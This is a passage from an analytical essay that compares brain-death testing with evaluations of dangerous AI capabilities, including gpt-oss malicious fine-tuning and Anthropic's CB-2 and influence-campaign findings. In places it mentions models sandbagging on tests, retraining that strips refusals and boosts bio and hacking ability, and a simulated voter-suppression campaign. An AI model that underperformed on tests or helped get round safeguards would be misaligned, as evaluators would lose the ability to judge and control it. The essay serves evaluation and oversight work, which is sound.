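A less sensitive test can be the better second test if it misses models for different reasons than the first. Suppose a developer's evaluation misses 10 percent of capable models. One outside team also misses 10 percent, but it uses similar methods, and for 8 percent of capable models a shared cause makes both evaluations miss the capability. Another team misses 30 percent, but for unrelated reasons. Adding the first team's test gives a combined miss rate of about 8 percent, while adding the second team's gives 3 percent.

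The table shows which checks could reveal a capability that a developer's benchmark had missed.

| Why the benchmark missed it | Repeat the benchmark | Different benchmark, same setup | New graders, same transcripts | Outside team with its own methods and a helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grading errors | No | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Refusals | Rarely | Rarely | No | Usually |
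| Weak prompts or tools | No | Rarely | No | Often |
| Sandbagging | Rarely | Rarely | No | Sometimes, if the team can retrain the model |
| Training after the test | No | No | No | Only if it tests the later version |

### What independence would require

An outside team should start by designing its own elicitation without seeing the developer's results. A tester who already knows that the developer found nothing may stop sooner, or may interpret a doubtful success as a failure. Chassé and colleagues kept their radiologists and examining doctors apart for the same reason. Complete separation would be wasteful, though, because the team might use its limited time to repeat work the developer had done well. A sensible compromise is to test blind first, then compare methods and use the remaining time to try what neither side has tried.

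The team also needs enough access to avoid the confounders in the developer's tests, which usually means a helpful-only model and permission to retrain it. Ideally, it would also use a different kind of evidence. Changing a model's internal activity, as Le and colleagues did, might reveal an ability that prompting misses, much as a scan can show blood flow in a sedated patient.

Independence is hard to measure. Evaluators could run two methods on models known to have a capability and count how often both fail. To show with 95 percent confidence that this happens less than 1 percent of the time, they would need to test 299 models and find no joint failures. If they tested only eleven, the number of password-locked models in Le and colleagues' main tests, finding no joint failures would still be compatible with a joint failure rate of 24 percent. For now, evaluators mostly have to argue for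 independence by identifying possible shared causes of failure and explaining why each would not affect both methods.

A track record of outside testing would help, but only if it included every model the outsiders tested. Suppose a developer delays or changes a model whenever the outsiders find a dangerous capability that the developer missed. A list of models released after clean results would then include none of the outsiders' successes, and their tests would appear to add nothing. The New York study may have made second examinations look useless in the same way.

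## Waiting periods and irreversible decisions

A brain that has just lost its oxygen supply may stop working for a time and then recover, so even a correct examination can be done too early. Doctors therefore wait before they test for brain death, to give any recovery time to appear.

### What an observation period does

A lack of oxygen can temporarily suppress brain activity, as Lewis and colleagues explain, and so can cold. Spears and colleagues recommend waiting at least 24 hours after a cardiac arrest, whether or not doctors then cooled the patient to protect the brain, because the brainstem may recover late. This wait differs in purpose from the wait for drugs to clear, because after a cardiac arrest a function may be temporarily lost rather than present but hidden by a sedative.

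Guideline Central lists the times in the current US guideline:

| Situation | Minimum wait before the examination |
|---|---|
| Brain injury from lack of oxygen, age 2 or older | 24 hours |
| Any acute brain injury, under age 2 | 48 hours |
| Body temperature of 35.5 °C or below | 24 hours after rewarming to 36 °C |
| Treatment to lower the pressure in the skull | Long enough to be sure that no function is returning |

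The guideline uses "must" for waiting until there is no potential for recovery, but only "should" for the specific hours in the table. The 24 hours are therefore a minimum, and a doctor who still sees a chance of recovery after that has to keep waiting. Doctors should not test infants for brain death before 37 weeks of corrected gestational age.

Some of the evidence for caution about cold comes from children. *Neonatal and Pediatric Organ Donation* mentions several who regained normal neurological function after an examination consistent with brain death. All of them had been in drowning accidents in cold water.

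Of the 78 national brain death policies that Lewis and colleagues cite, only 17 percent required an observation period after oxygen loss, and only two clearly set a minimum wait after rewarming. Brazil requires at least 6 hours of treatment and observation, or 24 hours after oxygen loss or rewarming, according to *Diagnosis of brain death in Brazil* (Westphal, Veiga and Franke, 2019). Its two examinations are 24 hours apart for infants up to two months old, 12 hours apart for children up to the age of two, and 1 hour apart after that.

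How much a wait proves depends on how quickly recoveries usually appear. Let r be the share of unresponsive patients who would eventually recover some function, and G the share of those recoveries that appear during the wait. If a patient shows no recovery, the remaining probability of one is:

r × (1 − G) / (1 − r × G)

Suppose r is 5 percent and 80 percent of recoveries appear within 24 hours. A day without any sign of recovery then lowers the probability of recovery to about 1 percent. If 80 percent of the remaining recoveries would appear on the second day, another day without any sign lowers it to about 0.2 percent. However, doctors don't have good figures for G, and the infant who began to breathe on day 43 shows that a recovery can come long after any practical waiting period.

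The question is easier to study when doctors declare death because the heart has stopped. Before they remove organs from such a donor, they wait to see whether the heart restarts on its own. An international panel agreed that five minutes is enough for an adult whose life support has been withdrawn (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026, *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*). *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* describes a Denver protocol under which doctors waited only three minutes before declaring one infant heart donor dead, and 1.25 minutes for two others.

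The neurologist James Bernat objected that the minimum safe wait is an empirical question, which doctors could settle conclusively only by observing many hundreds of patients. A large sample is needed because, at 95 percent confidence, seeing no restarts in three patients is compatible with hearts restarting as often as 63 percent of the time. Seeing none in about 300 patients would lower that upper bound to 1 percent.

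### Permanent or irreversible

The US statute requires an "irreversible" loss of brain function, one that nobody could reverse. The 2023 guideline instead requires a "permanent" loss, one that will not reverse on its own and that nobody will try to reverse.

The difference between permanent and irreversible loss is clearest when the heart stops. Five minutes after a patient's last heartbeat, resuscitation might still succeed. If the doctors have withdrawn life support and won't attempt resuscitation, the loss of circulation is permanent, though perhaps not irreversible. Another patient in the same physical condition would not be dead if doctors were still trying to restart the heart.

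Procaccio and colleagues' panel of 42 experts from 18 countries agreed that death should be defined as the permanent absence of brain function. They see this as a reason to revise laws that still say "irreversible", and argue that "permanent" fits better with what doctors can currently do. The argument is strong because an observation period can show that function isn't returning by itself, but however long it lasts, it can't show that no treatment could ever restore it.

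Fitzsimmons and colleagues object that a medical society can't override a statute. The word "permanent" also makes it harder to answer the complaint that declarations of brain death are self-fulfilling, because the doctors' decision not to intervene becomes part of what makes the patient dead.

Much can depend on that decision when surgeons use a newer technique. Once a donor has been declared dead, they sometimes restart the circulation in part of the body to keep the organs healthy. Procaccio and colleagues say that the surgeons must block or divert blood flow to the brain so that its function can't return. Critics can argue that a patient whose brain might recover if its blood supply were left open is not clearly dead. Supporters can answer that the surgeons are respecting an earlier, lawful decision to let the patient die. This may justify the procedure, but it doesn't show that the loss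 of brain function was irreversible.

In brain death, "permanent" and "irreversible" usually apply to the same patients, because no known treatment restores a brain after such a severe injury. With a new treatment, some losses that doctors now call permanent could become reversible. Findings about AI models also depend on the available methods, but those methods change much faster.

### Why a finding about a model ages

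A model with fixed weights does not recover, so evaluators who waited 24 hours before repeating a test would learn no more than if they had repeated it immediately. Each hour without signs of brain function strengthens the finding that a patient has lost it, but the finding that a model lacks a capability weakens with each month because people keep finding better ways to elicit the model's abilities.

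Suppose tests leave a 0.5 percent probability that people can get a dangerous capability out of a model, and each month brings a 0.1 percent chance that a new method will make this possible. After n months, the probability is:

1 − (0.995 × 0.999^n)

With a loss ratio of 100, the highest tolerable probability is about 0.99 percent. The finding would therefore expire after just under five months, even though nobody had changed the model or made a mistake in the test.

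A finding of absence should therefore state its date, the tools and computing budget behind it, and when it expires. Some events should also trigger a new test before then:

- someone publishes a better scaffold or training method
- the developer connects the model to new tools or lets it work for longer
- a user gets the model to do something that the evaluators could not
- a similar model turns out to have the capability

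A fixed expiry date is still necessary, because an attacker who finds a better method has no reason to announce it.

Tests can also detect a capability late. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, which treats danger as a level, also gives the chance that evaluators notice when a model has crossed a threshold. If their tests are equally sensitive at every level, it is:

1 − e^(−r × d)

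Here d is how far the model is above the threshold, and r is the sensitivity of the tests. If r is 1, the evaluators have about a 10 percent chance of noticing the crossing when d is 0.1, a 63 percent chance when it is 1, and a 95 percent chance when it is 3. They are therefore most likely to miss it just after it happens. Measuring danger on a single scale is a large simplification, but the lag would exist on any scale where slightly dangerous models are harder to recognize than very dangerous ones.

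A developer can also be wrong to assume that its next model will be much like its last. In capture-the-flag challenges, players break into a program to find hidden text. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 percent on these challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. If OpenAI had set a warning level at 50 percent, GPT-5 would have been 23 points below it, but a model released three months later would have exceeded it by 26.

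The scores come from two different models, so they show that a finding about one model can be almost useless for predicting the next, not that GPT-5 improved after its release. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company placed Astra at the higher "Critical" level in September 2026, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

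A developer's lead over other companies' models can disappear just as fast. About a month after Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, the difference doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better. A developer that holds a model back so that defenders can prepare may therefore give them only a few weeks.

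### Irreversible conditions and irreversible acts

The word "irreversible" can describe a patient's condition or an action. Doctors declared Zack Dunlap dead after wrongly concluding that his condition was irreversible. He survived because nobody had yet taken the irreversible step of removing his organs, so the doctors could withdraw the declaration and resume treatment.

Under the dead donor rule in transplant medicine, surgeons may not remove vital organs until doctors have lawfully declared the donor dead. Procaccio and colleagues' panel would apply the rule even when death is inevitable and the patient wanted surgeons to start earlier.

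AI developers can reverse some of their actions but not others. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can add filters or shut off access. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government issued a directive over national security concerns about their hacking abilities. The restrictions have since ended. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes the directive as a precedent for a later request to OpenAI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

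If Anthropic had published the weights, the directive could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that an attacker with a copy can also retrain the model to be more dangerous or undo its safety training. It adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

| Act | What people can still do if the finding was wrong |
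|---|---|
| Declare a patient dead but continue support | Withdraw the declaration and resume treatment |
| Remove vital organs | Nothing for that patient |
| Release a hosted model | Add safeguards or withdraw it, but not undo harm already done |
| Publish a model's weights | Warn people and strengthen defenses, but not recall the copies |

Even after a developer withdraws a hosted model, anyone it has helped write a working attack program keeps the program. The developer also has to notice the problem first, which may take months if an attacker is careful.

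### What it is worth to keep a decision open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed irreversible decisions. Someone who waits before flooding a valley to build a dam can still build it after learning more about the valley's value. Once they flood the valley, they can't act on what they learn. Economists call the value of being able to act on later information "option value."

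Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, publishing its weights would cause 1,000 units of harm. The model brings 10 units of benefit if the developer releases it now, but only 8 if the developer tests it first. The test catches 80 percent of capable models and never raises a false alarm, and the developer keeps any model that it catches private. The expected values are:

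- publish now: 10 − (0.01 × 1,000) = 0
- test first: (0.99 × 8) + (0.01 × 0.2 × (8 − 1,000)) ≈ 5.9

Testing is much better here than publishing now, even though the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth. Testing would still be better even if the delay cut the benefit from 10 to 3.

Now suppose the developer hosts the model instead, and would withdraw it soon enough to limit the harm to 100:

- release now: 10 − (0.01 × 100) = 9
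- test first: (0.99 × 8) + (0.01 × 0.2 × (8 − 100)) ≈ 7.7

With the same model and the same test, the developer should now release without waiting. Testing first would be worthwhile only if the delay reduced the benefit by less than about 7 percent.

Releasing the hosted model now, rather than testing it first, is the better choice only if withdrawing it would prevent at least about three quarters of the harm. A developer that wants to rely on withdrawal should be able to show how quickly it would detect misuse, and should have practiced shutting a model down.

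Waiting has option value only if the developer can learn something and would act on it. If the developer waited without testing and then published the weights anyway, the expected value would be 8 − 10, or −2, which is worse than publishing at once. The same applies to waiting for the results of a test so weak that capable models nearly always pass it.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a transplant. In Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, such losses count against waiting, so their argument supports comparing the losses from acting with the losses from waiting rather than a general rule against acting.

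### Releasing in stages

Developers can often take the reversible steps first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company keeps models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse before releasing them to the public.

In the example, a developer could host the model during the test and publish the weights only if the result was clean. If hosting provided the 2 units of benefit that would otherwise be lost to the delay, the expected value would rise from 5.9 to about 6.9, even if a capable model did its full 100 units of harm during the test. But hosting indefinitely would have an expected value of 9 if it brought the same benefit as publication. Publication after testing would have a higher expected value only if it brought a benefit of more than about 11 units.

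A limited release can also give outsiders time to test a model. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI, at the US government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" to allow time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 2026. Government testers may have classified knowledge of attackers that a company lacks.

Partners' ordinary use is weaker evidence, because trusted companies are unlikely to try to build a weapon. A preview without incidents is therefore little evidence of what hostile users could do. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would explore giving some defenders stronger cyber capabilities than other customers get. Tiered access like this can reduce the harm of a false negative even if the company learns nothing from it.

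### Testing a model before publishing its weights

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Developers of earlier open models often reported how frequently the models refused unsafe requests, but this is weak evidence of safety when anyone can retrain the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says that testing should include the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

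The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero while maintaining its abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

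For biology, researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It also scored lower than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, on three of the four main biology tests. It scored one point higher on the fourth.

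After the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, it improved only slightly on professional-level ones, within the margin of error. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

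OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either area, and the company published the weights. Wallace and colleagues also found that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Publishing a model adds less harm if attackers can already download an equally capable one.

That argument can fail when many developers use it. If each of ten open models is 10 percent more capable than the best one before it, no single release looks like a large step, but the last model is about 2.6 times as capable as the starting point. Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

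### How strong the study was

The test suited the decision because it examined what other people might turn the model into once OpenAI no longer controlled it. Those people might achieve more than the test showed. The researchers acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple scaffolds. An attacker could also continue the model's general training on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

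Outside review improved the work. METR (2025) examined the methods before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted 9 as adopted. For example, OpenAI trained the model on biology data that more closely resembled an important test, and retested its models after correcting an error in that test. But OpenAI asked METR only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. It also required METR to submit the review for approval before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

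METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for what counts as High. o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in protocols. The comparison with o3 therefore relied on the judgment that o3 itself was below the threshold, which seems to have depended heavily on one test. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them.

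The larger difficulty is that a finding can become outdated, while publishing a model's weights can't be reversed. A finding about a hosted model needs to hold only until the next test, but once the weights are public, it has to hold for as long as the model could add to the harm attackers can do. In the earlier example, a 0.1 percent monthly chance of a new method raises the probability that the capability is available from 0.5 percent to about 6 percent over five years. A developer planning to publish weights would need much stronger evidence at the start, or good reason to expect that defenses will improve or that better open models will make the old one irrelevant.

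The gpt-oss study may contain an example of this problem. Wallace and colleagues list wasting time and giving up too soon among the reasons the model failed at hacking. A year later, Kang and colleagues made two other open models much better at hacking, mostly by telling them to continue when they tried to stop. The same method might not work on gpt-oss, which also had trouble using tools. But it requires no retraining, so anyone with the weights can try it.

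Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. A year after the release, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, calls such tests a necessary step. It also recommends that developers consider other ways to alter a model, such as editing its weights directly or merging it with another model, and reports that current safeguards typically fail across this range of modifications.

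## How AI companies have reached and worded their findings

After testing a model, a company has to state a verdict, and the wording often determines which safeguards follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have worded their verdicts in five ways.

| Verdict | What the company claims | Example | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The model has reached the threshold | GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks (September 2026) | Released it with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities |
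| Treated as present | The question is open, but the company will act as if the answer is yes | Claude Mythos 5.1, known biological and chemical weapons (September 2026) | Applied the safeguards for that threshold |
| Not ruled out | The evidence is too weak to show that the model is below the threshold | Claude Opus 4, weapons (May 2025) | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| Inconclusive | The test cannot answer the question | Mythos 5.1, influence campaigns (September 2026) | Kept improving its safeguards while it developed a better test |
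| Absent | The model is below the threshold | Mythos 5.1, novel weapons (September 2026) | Applied extra safeguards anyway |

"Present", "not ruled out" and "absent" describe what a company believes about a model, while "treated as present" describes how it will act. A company can therefore use a term of each kind for the same model. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it applied the safeguards for that threshold. "Inconclusive" sounds much like "not ruled out", but it has not had the same consequences. When Anthropic's finding on influence campaigns was inconclusive for Mythos 5.1, it did not treat the model as having reached the threshold.

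### Anthropic from Opus 4 to Mythos 5

In May 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help people acquire biological weapons. It ran trials with volunteers, had experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and gave the model virology tasks and questions. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are stronger defenses against misuse and theft, so it released the model with them.

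Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied at the time, required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic adopted version 3 in February 2026 and first used it for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card came out that April. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of that card, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models, and when it releases a significantly more capable model, it has to discuss how that model affects the last report.

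A good argument for this change is that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. Anthropic says it may then spend less time on the question. But outsiders lose a simple way to hold the company to its policy. Previously, they could ask whether Anthropic had shown that a model was below the threshold. Now they also have to judge whether a broad risk assessment is reasonable, often without seeing all the evidence.

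Anthropic still uses thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons of either kind. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new ones.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can give such a team significant help without crossing CB-2, because it may still be unable to replace the team's leading specialist. But a reader who saw only "does not cross CB-2" could easily miss how much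 danger the company thought remained.

### The evidence that Mythos 5.1 could not replace a specialist

Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on Mythos 5.1 in September. Its evidence on novel weapons came from expert ratings, a team exercise, automated tests and a list of the model's weaknesses.

The experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. A 3 means the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A 4, the score closest to what CB-2 describes, means it provided rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists gave the model a 3, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

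The chemists' disagreement raises doubts about elicitation, because if one expert gets specialist-level help and another gets nothing useful, the result depends heavily on how each used the model. An attacker might use it as well as the most successful tester did. Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers.

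There were also few experts. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates there may have been fewer than ten. If nine experts rated the model independently and none gave it a 4, as many as 28 percent of similar experts might still give it one, at 95 percent confidence.

For the team exercise, Anthropic and the company Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with experts in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist, and three had a general microbiologist. If the generalists did as well as the plant disease specialists, that would suggest that the model could make up for missing expertise.

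The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall than the generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who were asked thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. The specialists' remaining advantage was in spotting technical details, such as a conflict between several resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

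These results fit poorly with a finding of absence, though they don't contradict it. The specialists may not have been among the few world-leading ones whom CB-2 concerns, and the teams wrote plans but didn't have to carry them out. All the teams also used the model, so the exercise tested how much specialist training still adds, not how much the model adds. Five teams are too few to settle even that, because the two specialist teams would take the top two places one time in ten if training made no difference.

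In another exercise, Anthropic staff scientists tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model. The model contributed a lot to choosing and refining an approach, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory steps. The scientists also needed their own expertise to ask it useful questions.

### What the automated tests could not rule out

Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2 came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unidentified experiment, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

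Anthropic set its lower benchmark at the 75th percentile of these people. Across eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 beat this benchmark on both parts of the task, and on prediction it also beat the 90th percentile. One attempt produced better predictions than the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the US labor market on this kind of task.

In the other test, the model had to predict whether 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly. The benchmark was the score of ESM-2, an AI model trained specifically on proteins. Mythos 5.1 beat that score using only its reasoning, without access to ESM-2 or any training data.

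Anthropic says both tests measure abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents. If Mythos 5.1 had failed them despite good elicitation, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to declare CB-2 absent. Because the model passed, the tests could not support that finding, and the company had to rely on its human evaluators.

The outside reviewers also question whether the RNA test showed Mythos 5.1's full ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50. Based on what such scientists earn, the reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its ordinary scores were below what it could achieve.

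### Weaknesses as evidence of absence

Anthropic based its finding mainly on four weaknesses. The model rarely had new ideas, and it presented guesses as figures. It also showed poor strategic judgment, since it developed even weak approaches when users suggested them and reassured users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Finally, it sometimes misrepresented what real papers had found, though it almost never invented citations.

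This is better evidence than an unexplained test failure, because it identifies what the model lacks. How strong it is depends on the user. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others kept the errors in their work. A well-resourced weapons team would probably employ good scientists, who might catch many of the errors. The model's lack of new ideas is stronger evidence than its errors, because a team can correct a bad estimate more easily than it can supply the insight it hoped to get from the model.

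Better prompts and software partly corrected some of the faults. To that extent, the faults were failures of elicitation and shouldn't count as evidence that the capability is absent. Anthropic says the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. It adds that it was modestly less confident because the helpful-only model may have had extra faults.

The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2. But they were judging the evidence Anthropic had published, so their agreement does not rule out flaws in how the company collected it. They found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had reported no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although METR had tested its ability to automate AI research. They suggested that an outside group should at least see all the evidence and be able to ask questions, as SecureBio did for one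 of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Why Anthropic added safeguards anyway

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 but gave it the same expanded safeguards as Mythos 5. These safeguards restrict access to biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic releases each of these models in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has the strictest safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is for vetted organizations. Anthropic first released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

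The earlier formula shows why a company might separate its verdict on a capability from its decision about safeguards. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 5 percent chance that the model had reached CB-2. It could truthfully say that the model was probably below the threshold. But if it considered a false negative more than 19 times as bad as a false positive, it should still act as though the capability were present.

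The drawback is that outsiders can't predict the safeguards from the verdict. In July 2026, Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 had not reached CB-2, but did not give it the expanded safeguards. Anthropic considers Opus 5 weaker overall, though it was the best model on the RNA test before Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have had good reasons to treat the models differently, but the threshold does not explain the difference.

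*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests that companies keep thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2 but add warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. A company could then say in advance which extra safeguards each level requires. This would be an improvement if the levels were specific enough, though evaluators would face the same elicitation problems at every level.

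The same question arose with the next model, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 keeps strong biology safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes from the model's system card and agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach CB-2.

In a new exercise, teams again had 16 hours to complete a scientific task, this time with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. However, no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The low scores support the finding that the capability is absent, but the time saved suggests that the models are becoming more useful to experts.

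Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what result would have led it to the opposite verdict. He expects models to improve a little at a time until one has crossed the threshold, and doubts that Anthropic's method would detect this in advance. He describes the decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them have been good. A company could respond to this criticism by stating beforehand which results would change its verdict, without treating any single score as decisive. For example, it could say that it would treat a model as having reached CB-2 if two experts gave it a 4 or if generalist teams produced a highly feasible plan.

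### Why the influence test was inconclusive

Anthropic also has thresholds for harmful manipulation. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10 percent human oversight, and to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing.

Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in a simulated social media environment, where it could create accounts, post messages and track the results. The environment sometimes banned the model's accounts or limited how often it could post. The model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in one scenario and inflame divisions within a country in the other. It attempted each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels.

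| Model (helpful-only version) | Voter suppression, median score out of 32 | Polarization, median score out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |

At the highest difficulty, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. First, the model scored at or near the test's maximum, so the test no longer distinguished well between models near the threshold. Second, Claude simulated the people the model was trying to influence, so the test did not show whether real people would trust the model or change their beliefs.

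The second reason is much stronger, because Tier 2 is defined partly by effects on people, which the test did not measure. A score near the maximum is some evidence that the capability is present, but it mainly shows that the test can no longer be used to rule the capability out.

Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "conclusively surpassed" the threshold. This wording puts the burden of proof on showing that the capability is present. For known weapons, the company did the reverse by treating the model as having reached CB-1, even though it was hard to be fully confident either way. Anthropic might consider manipulation less catastrophic, which would justify a lower loss ratio, but it did not give this reason. It said it was strengthening its safeguards while working on a more realistic test, and that the fully trained model refused both scenarios.

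### A finding close to the threshold

Anthropic's most disputed recent finding concerns AI research. The company fears that AI systems could speed up the development of even more powerful systems beyond what people can manage. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. Anthropic's models meet it if the company observes or expects progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to another cause, such as more computing power.

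Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to both this threshold and the one for novel weapons since the previous report. A company may need to revise a threshold as it learns more, but "below the threshold" may then mean different things in two consecutive reports.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

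In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the project, concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, citing METR's estimate of a factor of about 1.9 that could be as high as 3.

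Anthropic can reply that one indicator near 2× does not establish that overall progress has doubled for a sustained period. When it assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic said that it did "not observe a sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It added that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, which is the other way to meet the threshold. Anthropic also said that it was less confident than in earlier reports. These are fair reasons to say that nobody has shown that the threshold has been crossed, but much weaker reasons to conclude that it has not been.

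Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 40 percent chance that the factor was above two. The finding of absence would then be justified only if a false negative were at most 1.5 times as bad as a false positive. That might be reasonable if crossing the threshold created little immediate danger, as METR's view of the risk suggests. But an early warning is meant to give people time to prepare, so the company should not have to be sure before issuing one. According to Cotra, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

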